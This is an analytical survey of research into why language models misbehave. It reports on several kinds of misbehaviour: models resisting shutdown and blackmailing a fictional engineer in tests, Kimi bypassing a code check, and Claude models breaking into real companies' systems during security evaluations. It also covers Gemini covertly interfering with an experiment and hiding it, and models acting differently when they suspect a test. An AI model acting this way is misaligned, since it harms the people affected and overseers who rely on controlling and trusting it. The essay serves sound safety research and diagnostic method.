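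A model that chose at random, or always picked the first option, would score 50%, because each question appeared with its options in both orders. The models trained on ordinary text and on bad examples scored close to that. As with the near-even answers to opinion surveys, a rate of 45% may mean that the model had little preference either way. Removing AI discussion moved the rate away from 50%, which suggests that this text affects the model's choices, but the filter also removed much of what the model could have learned about such situations.

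Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

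OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. The documents were added in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and the models were then trained to reason, with no safety training. On the two-option questions, the good and bad documents still pushed the models in the expected directions, though less strongly. In more realistic chat tests, the two kinds of document gave mostly similar results, and models trained on either kind did at least as well as models given no extra documents. In tests of the models as agents, average scores did not differ significantly. The effect was largely confined to questions resembling the documents.

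In one test, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible origins of this behavior: rewards that accidentally encouraged it, a side effect of training for other skills, and a gap in the safety training that left the model with expectations from its pretraining text. They favor the third. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with no examples of tool use.

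In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied mainly to an AI called Claude. They also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and on stories about admirable AI. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such training lasted through reinforcement learning.

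These experiments show that documents can change the behavior, but not that science fiction originally caused it. As with the swapped labels in OLMo 2, adding good examples can suppress a tendency whatever its source. Removing the suspected stories from pretraining would be a more direct test, and only Tice and colleagues' experiments with small models come close to that.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a little later training can determine whether such effects last or fade. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a charter of fair rules or choose the cheapest crew. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example decisions in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fit both motives.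 In a later test where the motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

They repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed so that the dispatcher chose a cheaper crew over the fair one. The model then followed the charter 13% of the time. Contrary examples also reduced the rate of profitable choices from 92% to 46% in a model trained on documents about maximizing profit. Most conditions had only one training run and the setting is artificial, but the pattern held across several model sizes and amounts of midtraining.

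In conversation, the two charter-trained models were hard to tell apart. Both could describe the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate, although one had mostly stopped following it. An investigator who interviewed that model, or looked for the largest body of relevant training text, would have traced its motives to the charter and missed the 164 examples that determined its choices.

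## When an agent misbehaves: bad aims, a habit or a misread situation

Interviewing the charter-trained model would have given a false idea of how it would act. With agents, investigators have usually seen what the model did and need to find out why. Agents have disabled mechanisms meant to shut them down, blackmailed people in simulations and broken into real companies' computers. Any of these actions could come from a bad aim, a habit or a misunderstanding.

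*If we had a misalignment warning shot* divides harmful actions into misalignment, where the model knew that it was going against what the user wanted and went ahead anyway, and mistakes, where it caused harm without realizing it. "Knew" is partly a figure of speech, because one part of a network may drive an action while another part represents it as wrong. The essay therefore uses "motive" to mean any simple factor that helps explain a model's behavior across many situations.

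This division does not match the one between learned dispositions and structural artifacts. A habit of taking shortcuts may be learned, but a particular shortcut is misalignment only if the model recognized that the user would object. A learned habit can also cause a mistake. When testers planted defamatory claims about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's web search results, the model made up different results, which looked like deception. Anthropic found that the model had mistaken the claims for a prompt injection, an attack hidden in material that a model reads. Training had taught it to ignore such attacks, and it applied that useful habit here by mistake.

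Researchers call this kind of investigation model forensics. *Model Incrimination* applies it in six test environments, in two steps. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning for possible explanations. They then change the prompt or the environment and check whether the behavior changes as each explanation predicts. Since nobody can look up a model's true motive, they rely on agreement among several independent tests.

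For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and instructions did little to stop it. It mostly stopped when it had a human opponent. If it were generally willing to cheat people, we would expect it to have cheated more against a human, so the result suggests a narrower habit.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviors for which investigators found more innocent explanations. The examples were chosen to show that such explanations exist, so we can't use the list to estimate how common they are.

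### Resisting shutdown

The most disputed case comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organization. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. As Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, each model solved a series of math problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, it was told that its next request would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95% of trials.

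As Thorstad notes, this is not very surprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think that shutdown served any purpose except to interrupt it. The more informative trials included an instruction to allow the shutdown. When this instruction was in the user's message, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. When the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, the rate fell to 2%.

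Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, which surprised Schlatter and colleagues. Some models resisted in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Moving the instruction to the system prompt, which comes first, puts it further from the end of the text and changes who appears to be giving it. As in the mountain bet, the result could reflect recency, a habit of giving the user priority, or both.

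Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported that models might be developing a "survival drive". A team at Google DeepMind tested that idea by building a similar environment and running 1,000 trials of each version with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used a stricter measure than Palisade, under which a model complied only if its very next action was to request the next problem and so trigger the shutdown:

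| Version of the test | Complied |
|---|---|
| Shutdown warning during the task, with no instruction about it | 7% |
| Instruction in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task | 100% |

Gemini's written reasoning suggested uncertainty about which instruction took priority. In 33% of its failures to comply with the original version, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. There were fewer failures after an advance instruction, and 89% of them raised this possibility. The clarified instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 trials each.

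The third version both settled the priority and told the model to comply by requesting the next problem. Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently treating that as the way to accept a shutdown, and the strict measure counted this as a failure. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* credits the improvement to the clearer priority, while Thorstad emphasizes the explanation of how to comply. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

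The last row is the best evidence against a survival drive. A survival drive should make a model resist shutdown after finishing the task as well as before, whereas a drive only to finish the task would give it no reason to resist afterward. The fourth row is weaker evidence because the threat of being wiped came with an order to put shutdown first, and a strong habit of obeying such orders could have hidden a mild preference for survival.

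Palisade replied that it had never claimed a survival drive. It agreed that a drive to complete tasks explained much of the behavior, but pointed out that its own clarified instructions had not ended resistance in every model. The Google DeepMind team had also tried Palisade's wordings and found them less effective than its own. Palisade added that, with enough searching, researchers can find a prompt that removes almost any behavior, so one successful prompt is weak evidence of why the behavior occurred. Prompts that produce a behavior are weak evidence for the same reason, although Palisade says it found shutdown resistance in about the second setup it tried.

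### Is a drive to finish tasks harmless?

Both sides therefore mostly agree on the cause and disagree about how worrying it is. According to an old argument in AI safety, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal afterward. If that is right, a model with no wish to survive could receive a different task in every conversation and still tend to resist shutdown in each one.

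Thorstad objects that an agent can have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying switched on may not serve those goals taken together. GPT-5 and o3 fit this objection well, since a one-sentence instruction nearly ended their resistance to shutdown. Thorstad also points out that the test involved no serious harm and covered only one kind of task, and that the resistance that continued despite instructions came largely from one of the thirteen models.

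These are good reasons not to infer that future models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But an instruction can resolve only a conflict that somebody foresaw. The Google DeepMind team did not present its wording as a general solution, and described the remaining danger as accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm. Such an accident could still do great damage if the agent controls something important.

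The behavior seems to come from a learned drive to finish tasks interacting with an unclear situation. When Google DeepMind removed the conflict, the drive caused no harm. With the conflict in place, the same short instruction worked far better on GPT-5 than on Grok 4, so something other than the prompt must explain the difference. The models' training is the most likely reason, but neither research team could vary it.

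According to Fortune (2026), researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown, and all seven acted to protect the other model. One could test whether they did so out of loyalty to other AI systems by replacing the other model with an ordinary program that somebody seems to value. If the models protected the program just as often, a general reluctance to destroy things would explain the result better than loyalty would.

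### One line in the blackmail test

In the best-known version of its blackmail test, Anthropic gave Claude control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m., and Claude threatened to expose the affair.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarizes a follow-up by Hopman and colleagues. The prompt had contained an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut the blackmail rate in Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%. The instruction had directed attention to the threat of shutdown without mentioning blackmail or survival.

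Most of the 86% blackmail rate therefore depended on one line of the prompt. The remaining 18% doesn't measure Claude's underlying tendency, because the rest of the prompt still contained a threat, a deadline and a damaging secret. The other 68 points aren't purely an artifact either, because the line called for an analysis and something in the model turned that analysis into blackmail. Training on constitutional documents and stories also made blackmail much rarer, so both the prompt and the training can have a large effect. A study that tested every combination of the two would show how much of the effect comes from their interaction.

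An unclear task can't be the whole explanation either. In another version of Anthropic's test, the models had no explicit goal and the planned replacement shared the company's priorities, yet most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that survival was critical, and others distrusted the executive or the claims about the replacement. But what a model writes about survival may not drive its behavior, since Macar and colleagues found in another follow-up that sentences about self-preservation in the written reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate.

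### A model that avoids work

The Kimi K2 Thinking study in *Model Incrimination* found a disposition that did hold up under testing. The model, made by Moonshot AI, had to add an automatic check to a software library and then save a small change. The check blocked the save because the library already contained many errors. Kimi could either fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of trials.

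Kimi often mentioned in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, so the researchers considered laziness. If that was the cause, Kimi should take fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors, and the shortcut rate did fall smoothly as they reduced the number of errors. They also considered whether Kimi had misunderstood the job and thought it should leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have advised leaving them alone when asked what somebody else should do in that position, but it never did.

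A smooth decline could also mean that Kimi found long repairs difficult, since fewer errors make the job easier as well as shorter. The remarks about effort suggest laziness, as does the model's correct advice to others, though it may know what to do without being able to do it. A better test would add many errors that are tedious but trivial to fix. Kimi should then take more shortcuts if it is lazy, but not if it only lacks skill.

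The researchers then checked whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. Only a broad review would find the shortcut. If Kimi were trying to hide the shortcut, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after doing the job properly, but it did not.

The researchers conclude that the laziness is real and that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment. Some of Kimi's reasoning is evidence of misalignment, since it sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. That suggests it noticed that it wasn't following the user's instructions. But a model can depart from instructions because it thinks it has a better idea, without expecting the user to object.

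This kind of laziness is probably learned, like the goblin habit, though nobody has traced it to particular data or rewards. *Model Incrimination* also reports that cheating for reward is strategic in the most advanced models it tested but not in weaker ones, so the same behavior may have different causes in different models.

Other agents have the opposite habit and do work that nobody needs. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked agents to fix bugs that did not exist, so the right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini left it alone in 61.5% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest, a difference well within the margin of error of about 7 points. The accompanying rank test could not have found a significant trend, because even a perfect ordering of four settings gives p = 0.083. Changing the prompt helped much more than raising the reasoning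 setting. The study concludes that agents need to be told that doing nothing is acceptable, and suggests that training had not taught them to recognize a faulty request. As with shutdown, a clearer instruction can control a habit that training left in place.

### Break-ins during security tests

The cases so far took place in test environments where nobody could be hurt. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. It treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

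The test setup was faulty. Each model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's machine. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the prompt didn't say which systems were off limits. One model's target shut down automatically mid-task. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up, but a second fault prevented it from ending the task, though it tried seven more times.

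The models misread this situation in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional one. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that the organizers had included it in the exercise. To test this, Anthropic replayed the transcript from points around the attack, with and without small changes. Without changes, the model went on to access the company's systems in about 69% of replays. The rate was 67% when Anthropic added evidence that the company was a long-established business. It fell to 23% when a notice on the company's system forbade access, and in most of those cases the model read data without changing anything. It fell to zero when a message from the operator forbade access.

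The model therefore responded to permission, not to whether the target was real. This supports the view that it had misjudged what it was allowed to do, but it had also been careless. In its reasoning, it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of the replays. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that it did not cover them.

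The case of Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, is harder to excuse. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated only about 1% that way. Some of that gap is expected, because the copies were asked directly and the original wasn't. But at one decision point, adding evidence that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, while its rate of acting outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only a message stating outright that the system was on the public internet kept it from uploading the package by its original route.

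Anthropic describes biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep going even when that could cause harm. Neither is clearly misalignment or clearly a mistake. A model that fails to notice harm because its reasoning is biased toward finishing the task hasn't clearly understood that it is doing wrong, but it hasn't made an innocent error either.

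Reminding Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task worked best when the reminder was recent:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model keeps doing something because it has already been doing it. The decline could also be a recency effect, since each extra turn moved the reminder further from the end of the prompt. Replacing the extra turns with unrelated text of the same length would help separate the two explanations. If the reminder's effect weakened just as much, distance alone would explain the decline.

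The harm depended on both the setup and the models' tendencies. If the internet had been properly disconnected, no outside company would have been harmed. But other models given the same transcript often behaved better. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it held back in only about 23% of replays, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 held back every time. These replays are only a rough guide to how the newer models would act from the start, because they covered a single turn and the newer models were continuing another model's history. Opus 5 also did worse than some older models on another transcript.

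Training probably contributed to the difference. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, which may have taught its models to assume a simulation when in doubt. Anthropic did not find a single cause, and the milder biased reasoning that appeared in training did not become more common as training continued. Anthropic also compared Mythos 5 with a version that split off from the same checkpoint midway through training and received more exercises in behaving well, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model for stopping. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where higher is worse, that version averaged 2.8 and Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. The comparison shows that training can reduce the tendency but doesn't identify its cause.

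Letting the model stop also helped. In another incident, an unreleased research model had lost its target and begun looking elsewhere. When Anthropic added an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task in every replay within four turns of losing the target. But in replays that started later, when it was deciding whether the internet was real, it ended the task only 40% of the time.

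### When no bad motive turns up

None of the four incidents involved an attempt to conceal evidence, and Kimi did not try to hide its shortcuts. But finding no cover-up is weak evidence unless the test would probably have found one. Suppose a researcher ran Kimi's task 100 times and got 13 shortcuts, none followed by a cover-up. If Kimi covered up 20% of its shortcuts on average, there would still be a 0.8^13 ≈ 5% chance of seeing no cover-ups. Google DeepMind's thousand trials are much stronger in this respect, since zero failures in 1,000 makes a failure rate above about 0.3% unlikely, though only for that model and prompt.

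More trials don't help if the model would misbehave only in situations the test never creates. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for sabotage by three Claude models acting as research assistants and found none, although two of the models often refused safety research tasks. Its report, *Investigating models for misalignment*, warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that the institute's method might miss this.

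A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. UK AISI made its simulated workplace realistic enough that models could not reliably distinguish ordinary tasks in it from real use. They could still identify alignment tests when asked, apparently because of the tasks themselves. Suspicion does not always improve behavior. Some Gemini models have noticed that a scenario was testing for a particular bad action and then taken that action on purpose, as if the test required it.

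Anthropic ran into this problem when it recreated its security incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and Opus 5 did so in 31%. In all the harmful runs, the models wrote that something about the situation was fake, and they were right. So we can't tell from these rates how often the models would do the same if they believed real people were involved.

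Written reasoning is the usual source of hypotheses, but it may leave out or misstate what drives an action. Alarming sentences can have little effect, as Macar and colleagues' blackmail result shows, and the Mythos 5 incident shows that reassurance can be unreliable. When Anthropic asked whether its actions might harm real systems, Mythos 5 admitted the possibility in 13% of answers, but in 27% when Anthropic presented the question as a private note. Tools that read the network's internal state also gave weak signs of doubts the model had not expressed, though Anthropic considers these signs inconclusive. The second step of model forensics, changing the environment, matters because it can test an explanation without relying on the model's own account.

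Changing the environment can also give misleading results. An edit may alter more than the researcher intended, as with the combined instructions in the shutdown test. Two factors may also each be enough to cause a behavior, so removing either one alone appears to have no effect. A single transcript can mislead too. In one, the research model eventually recognized a real company and stopped attacking it, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays of the next ten actions. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting models' errors into a systematic part and a part that varies from run to run. A bad aim should produce errors that consistently favor the same outcome.

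Investigators sometimes find a model that appears to have knowingly defied its operators. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed twelve models in a simulated AI laboratory where the agent had reason to object to the experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In the run they describe most fully, it wrote in its reasoning that the team would reverse any open resistance, and it reported the experiment as a success. When questioned directly, it admitted that it had put its own judgment above its instructions and hidden what it had done. Ten of the other models never interfered covertly in a combined 200 runs, though many did so openly.

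A confused priority or a misread instruction can't easily explain that run, so it fits the definition of misalignment better than any other case here. Lynch and colleagues deliberately looked for failures and partly tailored the scenario to Gemini, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These rates are similar, but there are too few runs to rule out that suspecting a test affected its behavior, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Gemini may have deceived a team it believed was real, or played the role it thought the scenario called for.

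## How to decide between the explanations

The transcript of the Gemini run is consistent with both deceit and role-play. A test can separate two explanations only if they predict different results, so investigators should write down each explanation's predictions before running the test. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers studying deception and sycophancy often read too much into a model's behavior because they run too few experiments that change a possible cause.

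### What each explanation predicts

The table starts with the cheapest test. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run the tests in the top three rows.

| Test | Structural artifact | Learned disposition | Misread situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change order, padding or token splits, keeping the meaning | The rate follows the format | Little change, unless training taught a response to the format | Little change |
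| Clarify the instruction | Little change | A partial drop, if the model has also learned to obey | The behavior stops |
| Vary the topic and stakes, keeping the format | It appears on every topic | It follows whatever training rewarded, such as pleasing someone | It appears only where the misunderstanding is possible |
| Compare untrained, base and post-trained versions | The bias is there early | It appears or grows at some stage of training | No clear prediction |
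| Compare existing matched models | It changes with the tokenizer or architecture | It changes with the data or rewards | No clear prediction |
| Edit attention or activations | Opening a blocked path restores normal behavior | Changing a signal that training created changes the behavior | Changing how the network represents the situation changes the behavior |

An order test should put every item in every position. For questions with four options, *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) uses the orders 1234, 2413, 4321 and 3142. Each option appears once in each position and once directly after each of the others, so no option gains an overall advantage from its position or its neighbors. A separate version of the test keeps the order and changes only the labels, for example from letters to numbers.

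The size of an order effect can depend heavily on the rest of the prompt. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested Gemma 4 under ten prompt conditions. The model consistently favored earlier items, but the strongest effect was at least five times the weakest. A test that uses only one wording may therefore be enough to detect a bias, but several wordings are needed to measure its size.

Prompt edits can also test explanations unrelated to format. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a system that finds odd behavior in transcripts, proposes a cause and runs 5 to 15 prompt edits to check it. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameter names misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

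Karvonen and colleagues then asked other AI agents to predict the results of such edits. Agents with tools for reading the network's internal values did no better than agents that saw only the transcript. The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never showed whether the feature caused the behavior. Reading a network's internal values is therefore no substitute for changing something and measuring the result. *Why did my model do that* warns that even then, it can be hard to know what an edit has changed.

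Comparing versions of a model requires copies from different stages of training, such as the untrained networks used to study long prompts and the pretrained models used in cross-tuning.

Training matched models takes a lot of compute, but testing them takes little. TokSuite provides matched models for comparing tokenizers. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li, 2026) tested the effect of architecture by comparing Olmo 3, a transformer, with a matched hybrid that combines attention with recurrent layers. The hybrid was better at keeping track of people and objects in a text, while the transformer was better at closing brackets. *Mixing Matters* (2026) varied the data instead, comparing state-space models of the same design trained on two different corpora. The extra accuracy at the beginning of the prompt differed by 0.7 percentage points and at the end by 1.6,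 both within the margin of error. However, both corpora are broad collections of text, so a more unusual corpus might have made a difference.

### Edits inside the network

A researcher with access to the weights can change one step of the computation without changing the prompt. One method blocks certain positions from attending to certain others. Another, activation patching, runs the model on two prompts and copies internal vectors from the first run into the second. If the behavior in the second run changes to match the first, the copied vectors contribute to that behavior.

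In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) used both methods to study a format effect. They tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four-option reading-comprehension questions. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5% when it came after them, about the same as with no passage.

The suspected cause is the causal mask. If the options come before the passage, their vectors can't contain any information from it. The model can still attend to everything from the position where the answer begins, but it can match the options to the passage only at that position.

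Ok and Lee also tested two other explanations. The first was that the models might have forgotten the options by the end of the passage, but they could repeat them 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first. The second was that the models might have been unfamiliar with the order. Chat training data contains more prompts with the passage first, so if chat training had caused the gap, the gap should have been larger after that training. Across nine pairs of models, it was 14.7 points in the base versions and 14.1 in the post-trained ones. Adding five solved examples with the passage last raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.

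They then edited the path between the options and the passage:

| Prompt | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Passage first | None | 69.3% |
| Passage first | Options cut off from the passage | 42.5% |
| Passage last | None | 54.5% |
| Passage last | Option vectors copied from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
| Passage last | Options repeated after the passage | 62.8% |

On all four datasets, cutting the path lowered accuracy and supplying the missing information raised it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, treats two such results together as much stronger evidence than either alone, especially when the effect carries over to new examples.

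The sizes of the effects are harder to interpret. The cut left accuracy 12 points below the ordinary passage-last prompt, although the options couldn't read the passage directly in either case. The cut must therefore have done more than imitate the mask, perhaps because the network had learned to rely on the path it removed. Blocking attention to an equally long stretch of irrelevant text would show how much such a cut lowers accuracy by itself. Patching could raise accuracy whatever caused the gap, because the copied vectors come from a run that has already read the passage and may contain the answer.

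The mask hides the passage equally from all four options, so it also can't explain why the gap was 22.4 points when the right answer was A but 9.9 when it was D. Models that can't use the passage may favor the last option, or the one nearest to the passage.

Ok and Lee conclude that their results rule out the training data as the primary cause. But comparing base and post-trained models tests only the effect of chat training, and ordinary text may also tend to put a passage before the questions about it. They acknowledge that a network could in principle compensate for the mask by doing all the matching at the last position. Training matched models on text with the passage last would show whether they can learn to do this. Until then, the best explanation is that the mask prevents matching at earlier positions and training has not taught these models to compensate fully at the last one.

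Results from other architectures support the structural part of that interpretation. Falcon-Mamba, which processes text from left to right without attention, had a gap of 18.5 points. Flan-T5, whose encoder can process text in both directions, had a gap of 2.3 points. The gap also nearly vanished in Dream, a language model that can process text in both directions within a block.

An edit can also produce effects that the unedited network never would. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching a single direction in a feed-forward layer cut the right answer's lead over a wrong one by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer slightly increased it. One explanation is that the narrow edit activated a normally dormant pathway, though other researchers argue that such effects can still be meaningful. Ok and Lee avoided this problem by replacing whole vectors.

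Fixing a failure doesn't establish its cause either. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) studied agents that choose the wrong software tool. Boosting attention to the right tool's description made the agents choose correctly more often, and boosting attention to a wrong one had the opposite effect. But directly raising the output score of the right tool's name, without changing attention, worked about as well. Both edits require knowing the right answer in advance, so they show how to push the model toward that answer but not why it failed.

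### An invented case

Suppose a company uses a model to check hotel bills against a travel policy with a limit of $180 a night. The model approves 30% of the bills that exceed the limit. It may have learned to give people what they ask for. It may also fail to use the limit because a long claim separates the policy from the verdict, or it may apply the limit to the average nightly rate over the whole trip.

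The company runs each test on 200 bills, or on 200 parcels with the same numbers and layout:

| Version | Approved over the limit |
|---|---|
| Original | 30% |
| "$212" becomes "$212.00" | 30% |
| 2,000 irrelevant words added after the policy | 34% |
| Policy moved after the claim | 21% |
| Prompt states that the limit applies to each night | 27% |
| Parcels and a weight limit, nobody asking | 6% |
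| Parcels, with a customer asking for approval | 28% |
| Parcels, with a neutral sentence of the same length | 7% |

The way the tokenizer splits these numbers seems not to matter. A misunderstanding about the average could explain about three points, which is too small a difference to distinguish reliably from zero with 200 bills. The position of the policy matters more, but the customer's request makes the biggest difference, and the neutral sentence rules out the added length as the reason. These results favor a learned tendency to grant requests, although they don't show which stage of training produced it.

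The company should therefore test moving the policy with and without a customer request. Suppose the move lowers parcel approvals from 28% to 19% when a customer asks, but only from 6% to 5% when nobody does. Then the policy's position matters mainly when the model is already somewhat inclined to approve. If the company uses an open model, it can also run the tests on the base version, with a few solved examples in the prompt to show the task. If the request has a much smaller effect on the base model, that would suggest that post-training strengthened the effect.

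### Adding up the evidence

Several modest results can make a strong case if they are independent. The request and the policy's position can both contribute to the approvals, so to combine the results, the company needs a question whose answers exclude each other. It could ask whether training the model to resist requests or moving the policy would reduce approvals more.

Suppose the two answers start at even odds. The parcel result is four times as likely if training would help more, and a similar test with overdue library books gives a result that is three times as likely. If the tests are independent under either answer, the ratios multiply:

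1 × 4 × 3 = 12

The odds are now 12 to 1, or about 92%.

Now suppose the customers in both tests wrote "Please approve this", and the model may just have repeated the word "approve". If there is a 20% chance that this flaw would produce both results whichever answer is true, the evidence is much weaker. Without the flaw, say that the two results have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 if training would help more, and 0.2 each if moving the policy would. Allowing for the flaw gives

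(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 2.5

So 12 to 1 becomes about 2.5 to 1, or 72%. A third test with the same wording would add little, while rewording the requests could remove most of the doubt. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* similarly recommends collecting evidence with different weaknesses when no single result is decisive.

One way to estimate the ratios is to train a model for each explanation and compare how the models behave. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) did this for a simulated agent that might prefer either red or green pills. It trained one agent with each preference and used them to estimate how likely each was to take a given path. The equivalent for language models would be a pair of matched models, one with each suspected cause. Without such models, the ratios are judgments, so it helps to check whether the conclusion would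 still hold if they were half as large.

### Four tempting inferences

Removing a behavior through training doesn't show that training caused it, because training can also teach a network to work around its structure. A model trained to answer questions with the passage last might close Ok and Lee's gap even though the option tokens still couldn't attend to the passage. Extra reasoning has a similar effect without new training. In Gemini 3 Flash, it reduced the gap from 11.8 points to 2.0, probably because the model could compare the options with the passage as it wrote.

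A behavior that all transformers share isn't necessarily architectural, because they also share much of their training text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It lists overlapping data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible reasons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same base architecture had more similar errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even with different architectures and developers. Retrievers are a clearer reason for caution, because they favor the beginning of a document under three different positional encodings, and even without a causal mask, according to earlier work cited by Yu and colleagues.

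A behavior that varies between models isn't necessarily learned, because models also differ in depth, size and attention design. Rahimi and colleagues found that the influence of early words rose and fell from layer to layer in the first part of GPT-Neo, probably because its layers alternate between local and global attention. Li and colleagues found generally stronger position bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, although size affects both a network's structure and what it can learn. The prompt format can also create apparent differences between models. In *Mixing Matters*, changing the template reduced a transformer's advantage for early documents from 7.0 percentage points to 0.5, so two laboratories could disagree about the same model because they used different templates.

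A behavior that never appears in tests of the base model may still come from it, because it may be too rare to notice. If a base model does something once in 1,000 answers, a test of 100 answers has a 90% chance of missing it. Under the formula for training on rewards, with β = 5 and one extra point of reward for the behavior, training would then raise its rate from 0.1% to 13%.

The base model may also contain the ingredients of a behavior without producing it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a study in which training GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad examples made it misbehave much more widely. An internal feature that strongly controlled this behavior was also active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. The later training seems to have made the model use something it had already learned.

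### Can causes that interact be separated?

Someone could accept all these tests and still reject the distinction between structural and learned causes. A causal mask affects answers only through trained weights, and training data have no effect without a network to adjust. If the expense model approves a particular bill because of both its structure and its training, the objection goes, we can't work out what fraction of the approval is structural, just as we can't work out what fraction of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

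The objection is correct about single acts, but we can still compare the effects of changes. If we know a rectangle's length, we can calculate how much area an extra meter of width adds. Similarly, moving the policy lowered parcel approvals by nine points when a customer asked and by one when nobody did. Both figures are meaningful as long as the investigator states the starting point, though neither is a share of any single approval.

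An investigator who changes the architecture must also say whether the network was retrained afterward. Cutting an attention path in a trained model breaks something its weights rely on, as the drop to 42.5% suggests. A network trained without that path might find another way to do the task. The definition of a structural artifact concerns models built differently from the start, so editing a trained network tests for one only indirectly.

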